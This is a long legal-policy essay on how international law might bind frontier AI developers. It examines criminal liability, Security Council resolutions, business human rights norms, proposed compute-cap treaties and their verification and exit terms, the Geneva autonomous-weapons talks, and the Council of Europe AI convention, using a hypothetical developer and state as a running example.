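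International criminal law can hold people at a company liable even if their home state has passed no statute. Courts applied it to businessmen after the Second World War. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the poison gas used at Auschwitz, because he knew the SS was killing people with it. An executive who sold a frontier model to a government, knowing it would use the model for genocide, might face a similar charge.

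In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a February 2025 article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Pearce considers whether this body of law could help enforce a pause in AI development. The pause would take the form of a treaty that caps the computation developers may use, or limits the size of data centres or training runs. Because private companies are likely to do most of the work on advanced AI, Pearce recommends studying the International Criminal Court (ICC), the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on persons other than states. Scholars usually compare such a treaty with arms control and look to bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency for ways to enforce it.

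A particular concern in the article is the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company develops AI unlawfully in one country and profits from it in another. Brask could train its model in Ruvia and sell access to it in the forty treaty states. Each of those states can inspect data centres on its own territory, but Pearce thinks it is unreasonable to expect any one of them to review what a company does everywhere else.

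Pearce would borrow two features of the International Criminal Court. One is complementarity, under which the court acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute. The same rule in an AI treaty could leave most cases to national regulators. The other is the duty of member states to cooperate, for instance by arresting suspects and handing over evidence. Cooperation would matter a great deal for AI because the data centre, the engineers and the company responsible might all be in different countries.

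Pearce acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. The ICC prosecutes natural persons, while an AI treaty would mostly regulate corporations. The court also deals with genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, which many people would consider far worse than exceeding a limit on computation. Pearce also thinks states are unlikely, for political reasons, to bring dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. Above all, the article assumes that states have already agreed on an AI treaty, so its proposal could help enforce a treaty but not replace one.

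Prosecutors who charged AI developers with existing international crimes would usually fail to prove intent. Unless a particular rule provides otherwise, the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires both intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as mass death, the accused must have meant to cause it or have been aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. An executive who released a model believing it had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe would probably not meet that test. Those who assist a crime must generally act for the purpose of facilitating it, so even a supplier like Tesch, who knew what his customer was doing, might have a better defence before the ICC than he had in 1946.

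States could avoid this problem by creating a new crime defined by an act rather than a result, such as starting a training run above a compute threshold without a licence. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the accused meant to start the run and knew the relevant facts. But adding a crime to the Rome Statute requires an amendment, which the court may not apply to the nationals or territory of a member state that has not accepted it. The United States and China are not members of the court.

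*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on AI agents and criminal law, proposes strict liability offences for developers over systemic risks, which would remove the need to prove intent, alongside a form of group liability for companies. It would reserve intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI agent's guardrails. The strict liability offences would be sensible for a parliament to consider, since national criminal law often punishes companies for dangerous practices without proof that anyone intended the harm. Ruvia's parliament could enact such offences now but has not yet enacted any.

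Universal jurisdiction lets a state prosecute certain crimes wherever they happened and whatever the nationality of the accused or the victims. Israel relied on it, among other grounds, when it tried Adolf Eichmann in 1961. It covers only crimes that international law already treats in this way, and careless AI development is not one of them. The forty treaty states therefore could not use it to act in Ruvia's place, for example by arresting Brask's chief executive on a business trip.

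Even a peremptory ban might not settle who must prosecute. In 2012 the ICJ considered whether Senegal had to try Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, for torture. The court recognised the ban on torture as peremptory, a finding that the International Law Commission relies on. But it held that Senegal's duty to prosecute under the Convention against Torture covered only acts committed after the convention took effect for Senegal. A peremptory ban on dangerous AI could similarly require a treaty to define when prosecutors must act.

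Companies are harder still to prosecute. No international court has general criminal jurisdiction over them, and prosecuting individuals does not stop a company from continuing the same work under new managers. Civil claims offer slightly more hope. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada let Eritrean workers sue Nevsun, a Canadian mining company, over alleged forced labour, because it was not obvious that customary international law ruled out corporate liability. The parties settled before any court decided whether Nevsun was liable. The case also involved slavery, which international law has long prohibited. A claimant against Brask would first have to identify a similarly well-established rule that Brask had broken.

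### Legislation by the Security Council

The Security Council has a more direct way to overcome Ruvia's refusal. On 28 April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the vote was unanimous and that the resolution obliges every state to pass laws against the spread of these weapons. States must also not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain them, according to the text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

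The resolution applied without ratification, even to states that had never joined the treaties on these weapons. It also covers the weapons' means of delivery and requires states to secure related materials and control exports. A similar resolution on AI could require every UN member to license large training runs, test the resulting models for dangerous capabilities and guard them against theft. Ruvia would then have to pass laws to meet these requirements, and Brask would have to obey them.

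Ruvia would still have consented, in a sense, when it joined the UN, because Article 25 of the UN Charter commits members to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Most UN members had no vote on it, and some governments objected in 2004 that a fifteen-member body was legislating for everyone rather than responding to a particular crisis. The objection is serious, because a state that agreed in 1945 or 1960 to help suppress wars may not have expected the Council to instruct it on its criminal code.

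The Security Council can also put individual companies on its sanctions lists and require states to freeze their assets. This is probably the closest it comes to acting directly against a developer, but it still depends on governments and banks to carry out the freeze.

The veto is the main limit on this approach. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the text to a proposal President George W. Bush made to the General Assembly in 2003. The permanent members negotiated over an American draft for months before they opened the discussion to the ten elected members and the public. They had reason to agree, since all five possess nuclear weapons and none wanted terrorists to have them. The resolution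 also did not limit their own arsenals, because it defines a non-state actor as one not acting under the lawful authority of any state.

That definition would leave gaps if diplomats copied it into an AI resolution. Ruvia could license Brask and then argue that the company was acting under Ruvia's lawful authority. A government laboratory would be exempt even without a licence. The drafters would therefore have to regulate licensed companies as well as those acting without state authority, and some permanent members would be regulating their own industries.

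Those members disagree on whether international regulation is desirable. CNews reported that at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. The American and Chinese governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's frontier developers, so a veto by either would protect the companies that matter most. The Council could impose a baseline on Ruvia over its objection, but not on the United States.

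It is also unsettled whether the Council should deal with the subject. Four of its members (Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia) issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025. The statement took no position on governance, and Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes this to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that states should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and that accountability must reach the companies that build them. But Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted states to work towards this through the UN's new dialogue on AI governance and its scientific panel. Both were created by the General Assembly and lack the Council's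 power to make binding decisions.

A narrower resolution might have better prospects. The permanent members could disagree about how to regulate their own developers and still agree that criminals and terrorists should not obtain a model that can attack power grids. A duty to protect such models against theft would follow Resolution 1540 fairly closely. It would address Brask's poor security but would not necessarily require Brask to find out what its model could do.

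### The UN Guiding Principles and the treaty talks

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, come closest to a norm that applies to companies in their own right. They set out a state's duty to protect human rights, a company's responsibility to respect them, and victims' access to a remedy. The company's responsibility applies to every business, wherever it operates, whether or not its home state is able or willing to meet its own obligations. Brask would therefore have this responsibility even though Ruvia has no AI legislation.

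The principles ask companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which differs from the duty international law places on states. A company should identify how its activities might harm people, act on what it finds, check whether its measures work and explain publicly what it has done. For Brask, this would mean investigating whether its model endangered hospitals that depend on the power grid, and fixing the problem if it did. The word "responsibility" was chosen because the principles create no new legal duty, so nobody could sue Brask merely for ignoring them.

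Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said on 23 November 2026 that about 70 percent of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct, but only 10 percent commit to providing remedies for harm to human rights, according to ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026). The figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and cover companies in general, so AI developers may do better or worse. Türk called for a legally binding instrument and asked the technology companies leading AI development to build human rights into how they govern it.

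States have been trying to write such an instrument since 2014, when the Human Rights Council adopted a proposal by Ecuador and South Africa and set up a working group to prepare a treaty, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Binding treaty*. The group published a first full draft in 2018 and further versions in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023. Sixty-three states took part in the October 2025 session. CIDSE, which campaigns for the treaty, welcomed this as a significant political advance in its *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). After a week of talks in October 2026, however, the negotiators had settled only a new timetable, with the next draft due in February, according to taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*.

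States still disagree about which companies the treaty should cover, and the outcome would directly affect an AI baseline. China, Cuba, Pakistan, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states want it to cover only transnational companies. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil and several others want it to cover all companies, partly because they fear that exemptions would distort competition. According to taz, South Africa's position reflects its experience of foreign mining companies, while China and the Gulf states want to shield their own state-owned firms. If the treaty covered only transnational companies, it might not apply to a developer that worked entirely within one country, even though that developer's model could cause damage anywhere.

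Negotiators also disagree about whether victims should be allowed to sue in the country where a company has its headquarters or only where the harm occurred. Under the narrower rule, victims of a power cut caused by Brask's model would have to sue in their own courts, which might struggle to collect damages from a company with all its assets in Ruvia.

The voluntary principles have had some legal effect, because they encouraged several states, including Germany in 2021, to make human rights due diligence compulsory. The European Union adopted a directive on it in 2024. The proposed treaty would also work through national law, by obliging the states that sign it to regulate companies. Ruvia could decline to sign that treaty as well.

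## The case for a treaty among states

Many of the people who worry most about frontier AI want a treaty on it. They accept that a treaty binds only its parties, so Ruvia could decline to sign, but they think the other sources of law leave too much open. Due diligence, for example, sets no compute threshold and gives Ruvia's neighbours no right to send inspectors into Brask's data centre. Treaty advocates want governments to negotiate those details and write them down.

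### What a negotiated text can supply

Most proposals regulate training runs above a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found little agreement on the number. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an early draft of a moratorium, suggested 10²¹ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models with systemic risk. A general duty of care cannot supply a threshold, but treaty negotiators could agree on one, and every party would then know which training runs the rule covered.

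The power to inspect also has to come from consent. When states joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, they agreed to let an international agency make challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to a site where one party suspects another of cheating. Customary law gives nobody a similar right to enter a data centre.

Advocates also value reciprocity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against superintelligence, has drafted an agreement. Its short *Summary* (2026) describes the race to build more capable AI as a coordination problem in which no state gains from machines that escape control, but each fears falling behind its rivals. Under a treaty, a government could tell its own developers that foreign competitors faced the same limit, and could check that they did.

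A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty proposal, argues that cheating on the treaty would be unusually self-destructive, since a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone, including the people who built it. That should discourage governments that believe in the danger, but one that thinks it could control the system would still be tempted to cheat.

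### Three designs

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, under which a developer may train models above a threshold only while auditors find the risk acceptable. The main auditors would be AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. They would set and revise the threshold, and examine models during development with access to their inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

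The audits are the weak point of this design. Small changes in how testers word a question can alter a model's results, and no one can foresee every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this and quote the UK's institute as saying that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Two institutes might therefore disagree about whether the same results justify ordering a pause. They would also have to trust each other's work, because security rules may prevent an institute from closely examining models developed abroad.

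If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids much of this difficulty by prohibiting large training runs outright. It is a model treaty from the companion website to a book by two MIRI researchers. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, parties would also ban steps towards it:

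- Parties would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10²³.
- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a party would have to report to a new International Superintelligence Agency beforehand. The agency could refuse permission or pause the run.
- The agency would classify research that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to train as either controlled or banned.

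Chips are easier to find than software, so the agency would concentrate on them. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and readings of power use would help the agency determine what the chips were doing. A majority of the agency's fifteen-member council could order a challenge inspection, and the host state would have 24 hours to grant access. This system is more feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

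The model treaty's limits would be severe. By MIRI's account, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Each used over ten times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses and admit that they are not well versed in international law. A government would sign such a treaty only if it were convinced that the danger was real and near.

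In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, a treaty in which states first accept broad duties and then settle the details in further agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention, for example, sets out an objective and general commitments, and it created a conference of the parties that adopts protocols. States can join such a treaty before they know exactly what it will require of them, which may suit a technology whose abilities are hard to predict. Their proposed convention would be separate from the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, which has exceptions for national defence.

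Vague duties may never be made specific. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid, with specific duties where states already agree. These might include outright bans, or red lines, on some highly advanced systems, such as those that could make long-range plans or that criminals could very easily misuse. The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, possibly with deadlines, and provide for some verification from the start.

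| | Conditional AI safety treaty | Model treaty against superintelligence | Framework convention with protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above a threshold that safety institutes set and revise | Training above 10²² FLOP (report) or 10²⁴ FLOP (ban); chip clusters above sixteen H100s | No single trigger; red lines first, with room for thresholds in protocols |
| Core duty | Submit models to audits, and pause if the risk is unacceptable | Prevent superintelligence and the training and research that lead to it | Broad duties on safety and shared benefits; exact duties where states agree |
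| Verification | Cloud providers' reports, chip sales records, remote sensing, inspections | Continuous monitoring of chips, challenge inspections, protection for whistleblowers | Basic checks at first, which the parties can strengthen |
| Non-parties | Trade and a share of AI's benefits as reasons to join; the US and China must be parties | No AI chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | Market access and other benefits for states that comply |
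| Exit | No terms proposed | Twelve months' notice and removal of the relevant hardware | No terms proposed |

The conditional treaty and the framework convention need exit terms. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without such terms may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

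### Leaving a treaty, and ending it

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that governments will want to know how a limit on AI ends before they accept it. Finke examined earlier treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer and found none that lists the conditions for ending the whole agreement. Their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

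In the paper's scenario, China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computation used to train AI, while a few weaker states stay out. The parties could then raise the cap in steps as AI became safer to develop. Choosing the condition for each step is difficult. It should track the real danger even when companies with a lot of money at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. Governments also need to be able to verify that it has been met, and they will want to keep some discretion.

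No condition that Finke considers does well on all of these. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race. The parties could instead wait for a period without AI accidents. However, good behaviour by restricted systems reveals little about unrestricted ones, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident. A condition based on progress in safety research would track the danger best, but experts have no agreed test for how much progress is enough.

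Finke recommends imposing the cap for five years and using that time to set up an organisation that proposes the conditions. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in which states committed to research before they knew which measures to take. That convention imposed no binding cuts during the research, whereas Finke's cap would apply from the start. But the agreement lapses unless the parties extend it, so a government that wanted to resume unrestricted training could apparently reject every proposed condition and wait.

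Individual parties could also withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke's example is an outside state that suddenly acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that had to give longer notice might lose its lead. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because such clauses have caused trouble before. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and many other parties still do not recognise its withdrawal.

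The model treaty's longer notice period of twelve months protects the states that remain. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under the agency's supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could still use force against it. It could legally leave the treaty but would find it very hard to resume the work the treaty had stopped. Governments that want the option to leave if a rival pulls ahead would probably see little value in this right to withdraw.

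### Pressure on states that stay out

A treaty cannot oblige Ruvia to test Brask's model, but the parties can agree to put states that refuse to join at a disadvantage. The standard example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 4 binds only the parties, which had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to them from 1993. The parties also listed products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and restricted imports of those products from non-parties.

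A state outside the protocol could keep making and using the chemicals without breaching it, but lost customers and suppliers each time another country joined. Article 4 also lets the parties trade with an outsider despite the trade ban if they determine that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and it has submitted data to show this.

The protocol required the parties to consider extending the trade restrictions to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a controlled solvent. In 1993 they decided that a ban on these goods was not feasible. The protocol now has 198 parties, though trade restrictions were not the only reason to join. Richer parties also paid into a fund that helped developing countries meet the costs, and manufacturers found substitutes for many uses.

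The forty states with the testing treaty could refuse to sell AI chips to Ruvia, as Montreal's parties did with the chemicals. They could also keep Brask's model off their markets, as Montreal's parties did with refrigerators. They would find it much harder to exclude ordinary goods that a Ruvian factory had designed with the model's help. An exception like Montreal's would let Ruvia keep trading without joining the treaty if it passed a testing law and shared the results.

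Scholefield and colleagues report that Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed a scheme of this kind. An international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have enforcement mechanisms. Villalobos and Maas add that market access might persuade states to comply even if they never join.

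This kind of pressure works only if the outsider needs the parties more than they need it. Ruvia presumably buys its chips abroad, so it would suffer. If the United States stayed out, the parties would be cutting themselves off from most of the leading models and from the company that designs most of the chips. This is one reason Scholefield and colleagues insist that the United States and China must both take part.

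The model treaty allows much harsher measures. In Article I, each party promises to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent non-party states from developing superintelligence. A party could comply simply by not interfering. Only parties could own AI chips and chip factories that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence, and the agency would normally refuse permission to sell such chips to non-parties. The draft has no express exception for non-party states that follow the rules.

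Despite that wording, the parties could only stop selling chips to Ruvia. They could not make it illegal for Ruvia, as a non-party, to keep the chips it already has.

Article XII of the draft raises a more serious legal problem. A party with credible evidence that any state or company was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the party would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Parties would promise not to regard such a strike as aggression. But that promise would not affect Ruvia's rights, so Ruvia could call a strike on Brask's data centre an unlawful use of force.

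MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies to an armed attack. Lawyers have long argued about whether a state may strike before an attack is imminent, and a training run isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense. MIRI also cites Chapter VII of the Charter as a precedent for lawful military action, but Chapter VII gives that power to the Security Council. The prohibition of aggression is also peremptory, so states cannot authorise aggression by treaty. More practically, MIRI argues that states have always acted against grave threats to their security, and that a treaty could at least make them explain and limit what they do. That is a reasonable argument for restraint among the parties, but it would not make the strike against Ruvia lawful.

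### The Geneva talks of November 2026

A treaty also takes time to negotiate. The model treaty's notes record that START, the 1991 agreement that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent talks between two governments. Frontier AI changes much faster than missiles did, and some researchers want regulators to revise compute thresholds every couple of months.

Recent talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons suggest how slowly a larger group can move. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, whose review conference ended on 21 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.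 UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, but the position of several other military powers is less clear. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, describes European and NATO states, China and Iran as supporting a new protocol or open to one. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opposing a new binding law and favouring a non-binding agreement. The two descriptions are unlikely to both be accurate for France and Germany.

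The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block agreement on new measures, according to Khaama Press. If the roughly 100 states in favour of binding rules were all parties, they made up more than three quarters of the membership. That would be enough under most voting rules, but in Geneva they could not even open negotiations. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks from the first day, while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept.

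After a night of bargaining, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He said the next two years' work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The parties left open whether the instrument will be binding. They must also agree on it by consensus, so any state that blocked a stronger text this year can do so again in 2028.

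This is a discouraging precedent for frontier AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, complained that states had agreed merely to talk about these weapons for a fourteenth year. Those states already had a forum and a body of humanitarian law to build on. Negotiators on frontier AI would have much less to build on, and they would be asking states to accept more, including inspections of some of the most valuable data centres in the world.

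### How treaty advocates reply

Advocates can answer that other treaties need not follow the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties, according to Antena 3, have adopted no new weapons law in thirty years. When talks there stalled over cluster munitions, willing states negotiated a ban elsewhere and adopted it in 2008. The model treaty would use majority voting once in force. The agency's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the council approved it. This would avoid amendments that bind only the parties that accept them.

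But states that leave the consensus forum to negotiate a treaty elsewhere may lose the countries whose participation matters most. The United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions ban. Finke notes that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 95 signatories, none of which possesses nuclear weapons. A similar treaty on frontier AI could have a hundred parties and still apply to hardly any frontier developers.

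The other way around the problem is to start with the few states where those developers are based. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the full version of MIRI's later draft, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's summary describes it as an agreement between those two countries that others would join later. The two countries would govern it by unanimous decision, and inspectors from both would have to approve each large training run. Two vetoes are easier to manage than 128, but either government could still block a change in the rules.

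MIRI does not expect the two governments to sign such a document straight away. It suggests that they first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would accept binding limits only after testing ways to verify them. The two governments have moved a little in this direction. The United States said in Geneva that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week.

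Governments can also act quickly when they want to. Villalobos and Maas point out that states concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after the Vienna ozone convention, and that the protocol took effect only four months after the convention did. But this is the exception in their figures. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took effect eleven and twenty-two years after the UN climate convention did, and two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took ten and twenty-one. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom they cite, attributes such delays to deadlock, which often leads states to choose a framework convention and is still there when they try to write the protocols.

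Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change matters quickly. Scholefield and colleagues similarly think people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report AI incidents now. Both arguments support having a treaty text ready, but they do not show that a crisis would come early enough, or that frightened governments would choose a treaty over a race.

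Starting with a few states also risks creating rival regimes. Villalobos and Maas warn of one treaty for the United States and its allies and another, possibly led by China, for developing countries that feel excluded. Resentment at exclusion was visible in Geneva. Antena 3 reports that an Egyptian delegation shouted at the president there after several non-member states were shut out of the negotiations. An agreement between the United States and China would avoid this split and cover most frontier developers, but it would bind only those two states. Ruvia would have had no part in writing it and would have no obligations under it, although Brask might soon be unable to buy chips.

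## What existing treaties already require of AI developers

Governments have already agreed on some rules that apply to AI developers, although no treaty in force sets a compute threshold or provides for inspections of data centres. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention is the first binding treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. Two much older treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, including any designed with AI. Almost every state has joined both, so Ruvia probably has too.

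### The Council of Europe's framework convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. States have been able to sign its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law since 5 September 2024. Rotenberg (2025) reprints the text and its official explanatory report in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. He took part in the drafting, as did observers from eleven states outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

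Under Article 16, each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use and after any significant change. Each party must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Other articles require remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and at least one independent body in each country to oversee compliance.

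A party could use Article 16 to make a company like Brask test whether its model can attack power grids, but the convention does not clearly oblige a party to do so. According to the explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to regulate AI technologies as such, and each party decides which measures suit the severity and likelihood of the harm. The convention contains no compute threshold and no list of dangerous capabilities. Adding either by amendment would be slow, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

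Article 3 lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, whether an agency or a company carries them out, although those activities must still comply with international law. It excludes national defence altogether. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, reports that the United States had wanted the convention to cover national security. American officials reasoned that governments such as China's could then join only by accepting limits on their security uses of AI. The European Commission had no mandate from EU member states to include the subject, and the Americans gave way.

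Research and development are also exempt while a system is not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Many proposed baseline rules would apply during training, when this exemption usually holds. According to the explanatory report, a system released later should in principle comply in its design and development too. However, a developer might let only its own staff use its best model, and neither Article 3 nor its commentary settles whether that makes the model "available". Parties must still, as appropriate, tell each other about significant risks to human rights that arise in research or in private companies, which is the closest the convention comes to a warning system.

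### The choice over private developers

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and to declare how it will do so. A party may extend the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

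This choice was one of the most disputed points in the negotiations. Hoxtell explains that the United States would accept binding rules only for the public sector, because its negotiators had no domestic law on private AI development to build on. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position. The Commission wanted the rules to cover companies unless a state opted out, but the final text lets states opt in instead. Every party still has a binding duty to address private risks, so Hoxtell slightly overstates the legal position in describing the result as exempting most private activity. But the duty could be very light in practice because, according to the explanatory report, a party may not need new legislation and may use voluntary measures. A government satisfied with Brask's own promise to test its model could therefore argue that it had complied.

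The baseline for private developers depends on what each government chooses, and the declarations made so far differ. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, for companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Ukraine has opted for other appropriate measures but has not specified them. The US State Department, which Rotenberg quotes, described the convention as setting a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments".

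### Signature and ratification

In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed the EU and twenty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, as signatories of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least four more ratifications are needed, three of them from members.

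China took no part in the negotiations, so it cannot sign. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe could invite China to join, but only if all the parties consent. If Ruvia lies outside Europe, it would need the same invitation.

A signature has some legal effect even without ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report, cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's description of the AI convention as "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments can claim credit for signing it without changing their own laws. Portfolio suggests that they may be slow to ratify because of parliamentary procedure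 and because ratification would activate the conference of the parties, which could monitor how states carry out the convention and develop shared expectations but could not punish anyone.

A two-year delay is not unusual. The Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and took effect only in 1985, yet 55 states have since ratified it, including nine from outside the organisation. The AI convention could grow in the same way. But its negotiators gave up precise duties in the hope of attracting more states, and it has only one ratification so far.

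### Why the weapons bans cover AI

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and has 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (*Biological Weapons Convention*). Parties may never develop, make, store or acquire germs or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in kinds or amounts that peaceful purposes cannot justify. The convention also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, according to the text published by Kenya's interior ministry (2024).

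These bans depend on what an agent is for, so the drafters did not have to foresee genome editing or language models. A state that has a virus designed with an AI model and has no peaceful use for it is in breach, just as if its scientists had bred the virus by hand. Software built to steer a drone that spreads anthrax would probably count as prohibited equipment. A general-purpose model would not, because it is neither a biological agent nor equipment designed to deliver one.

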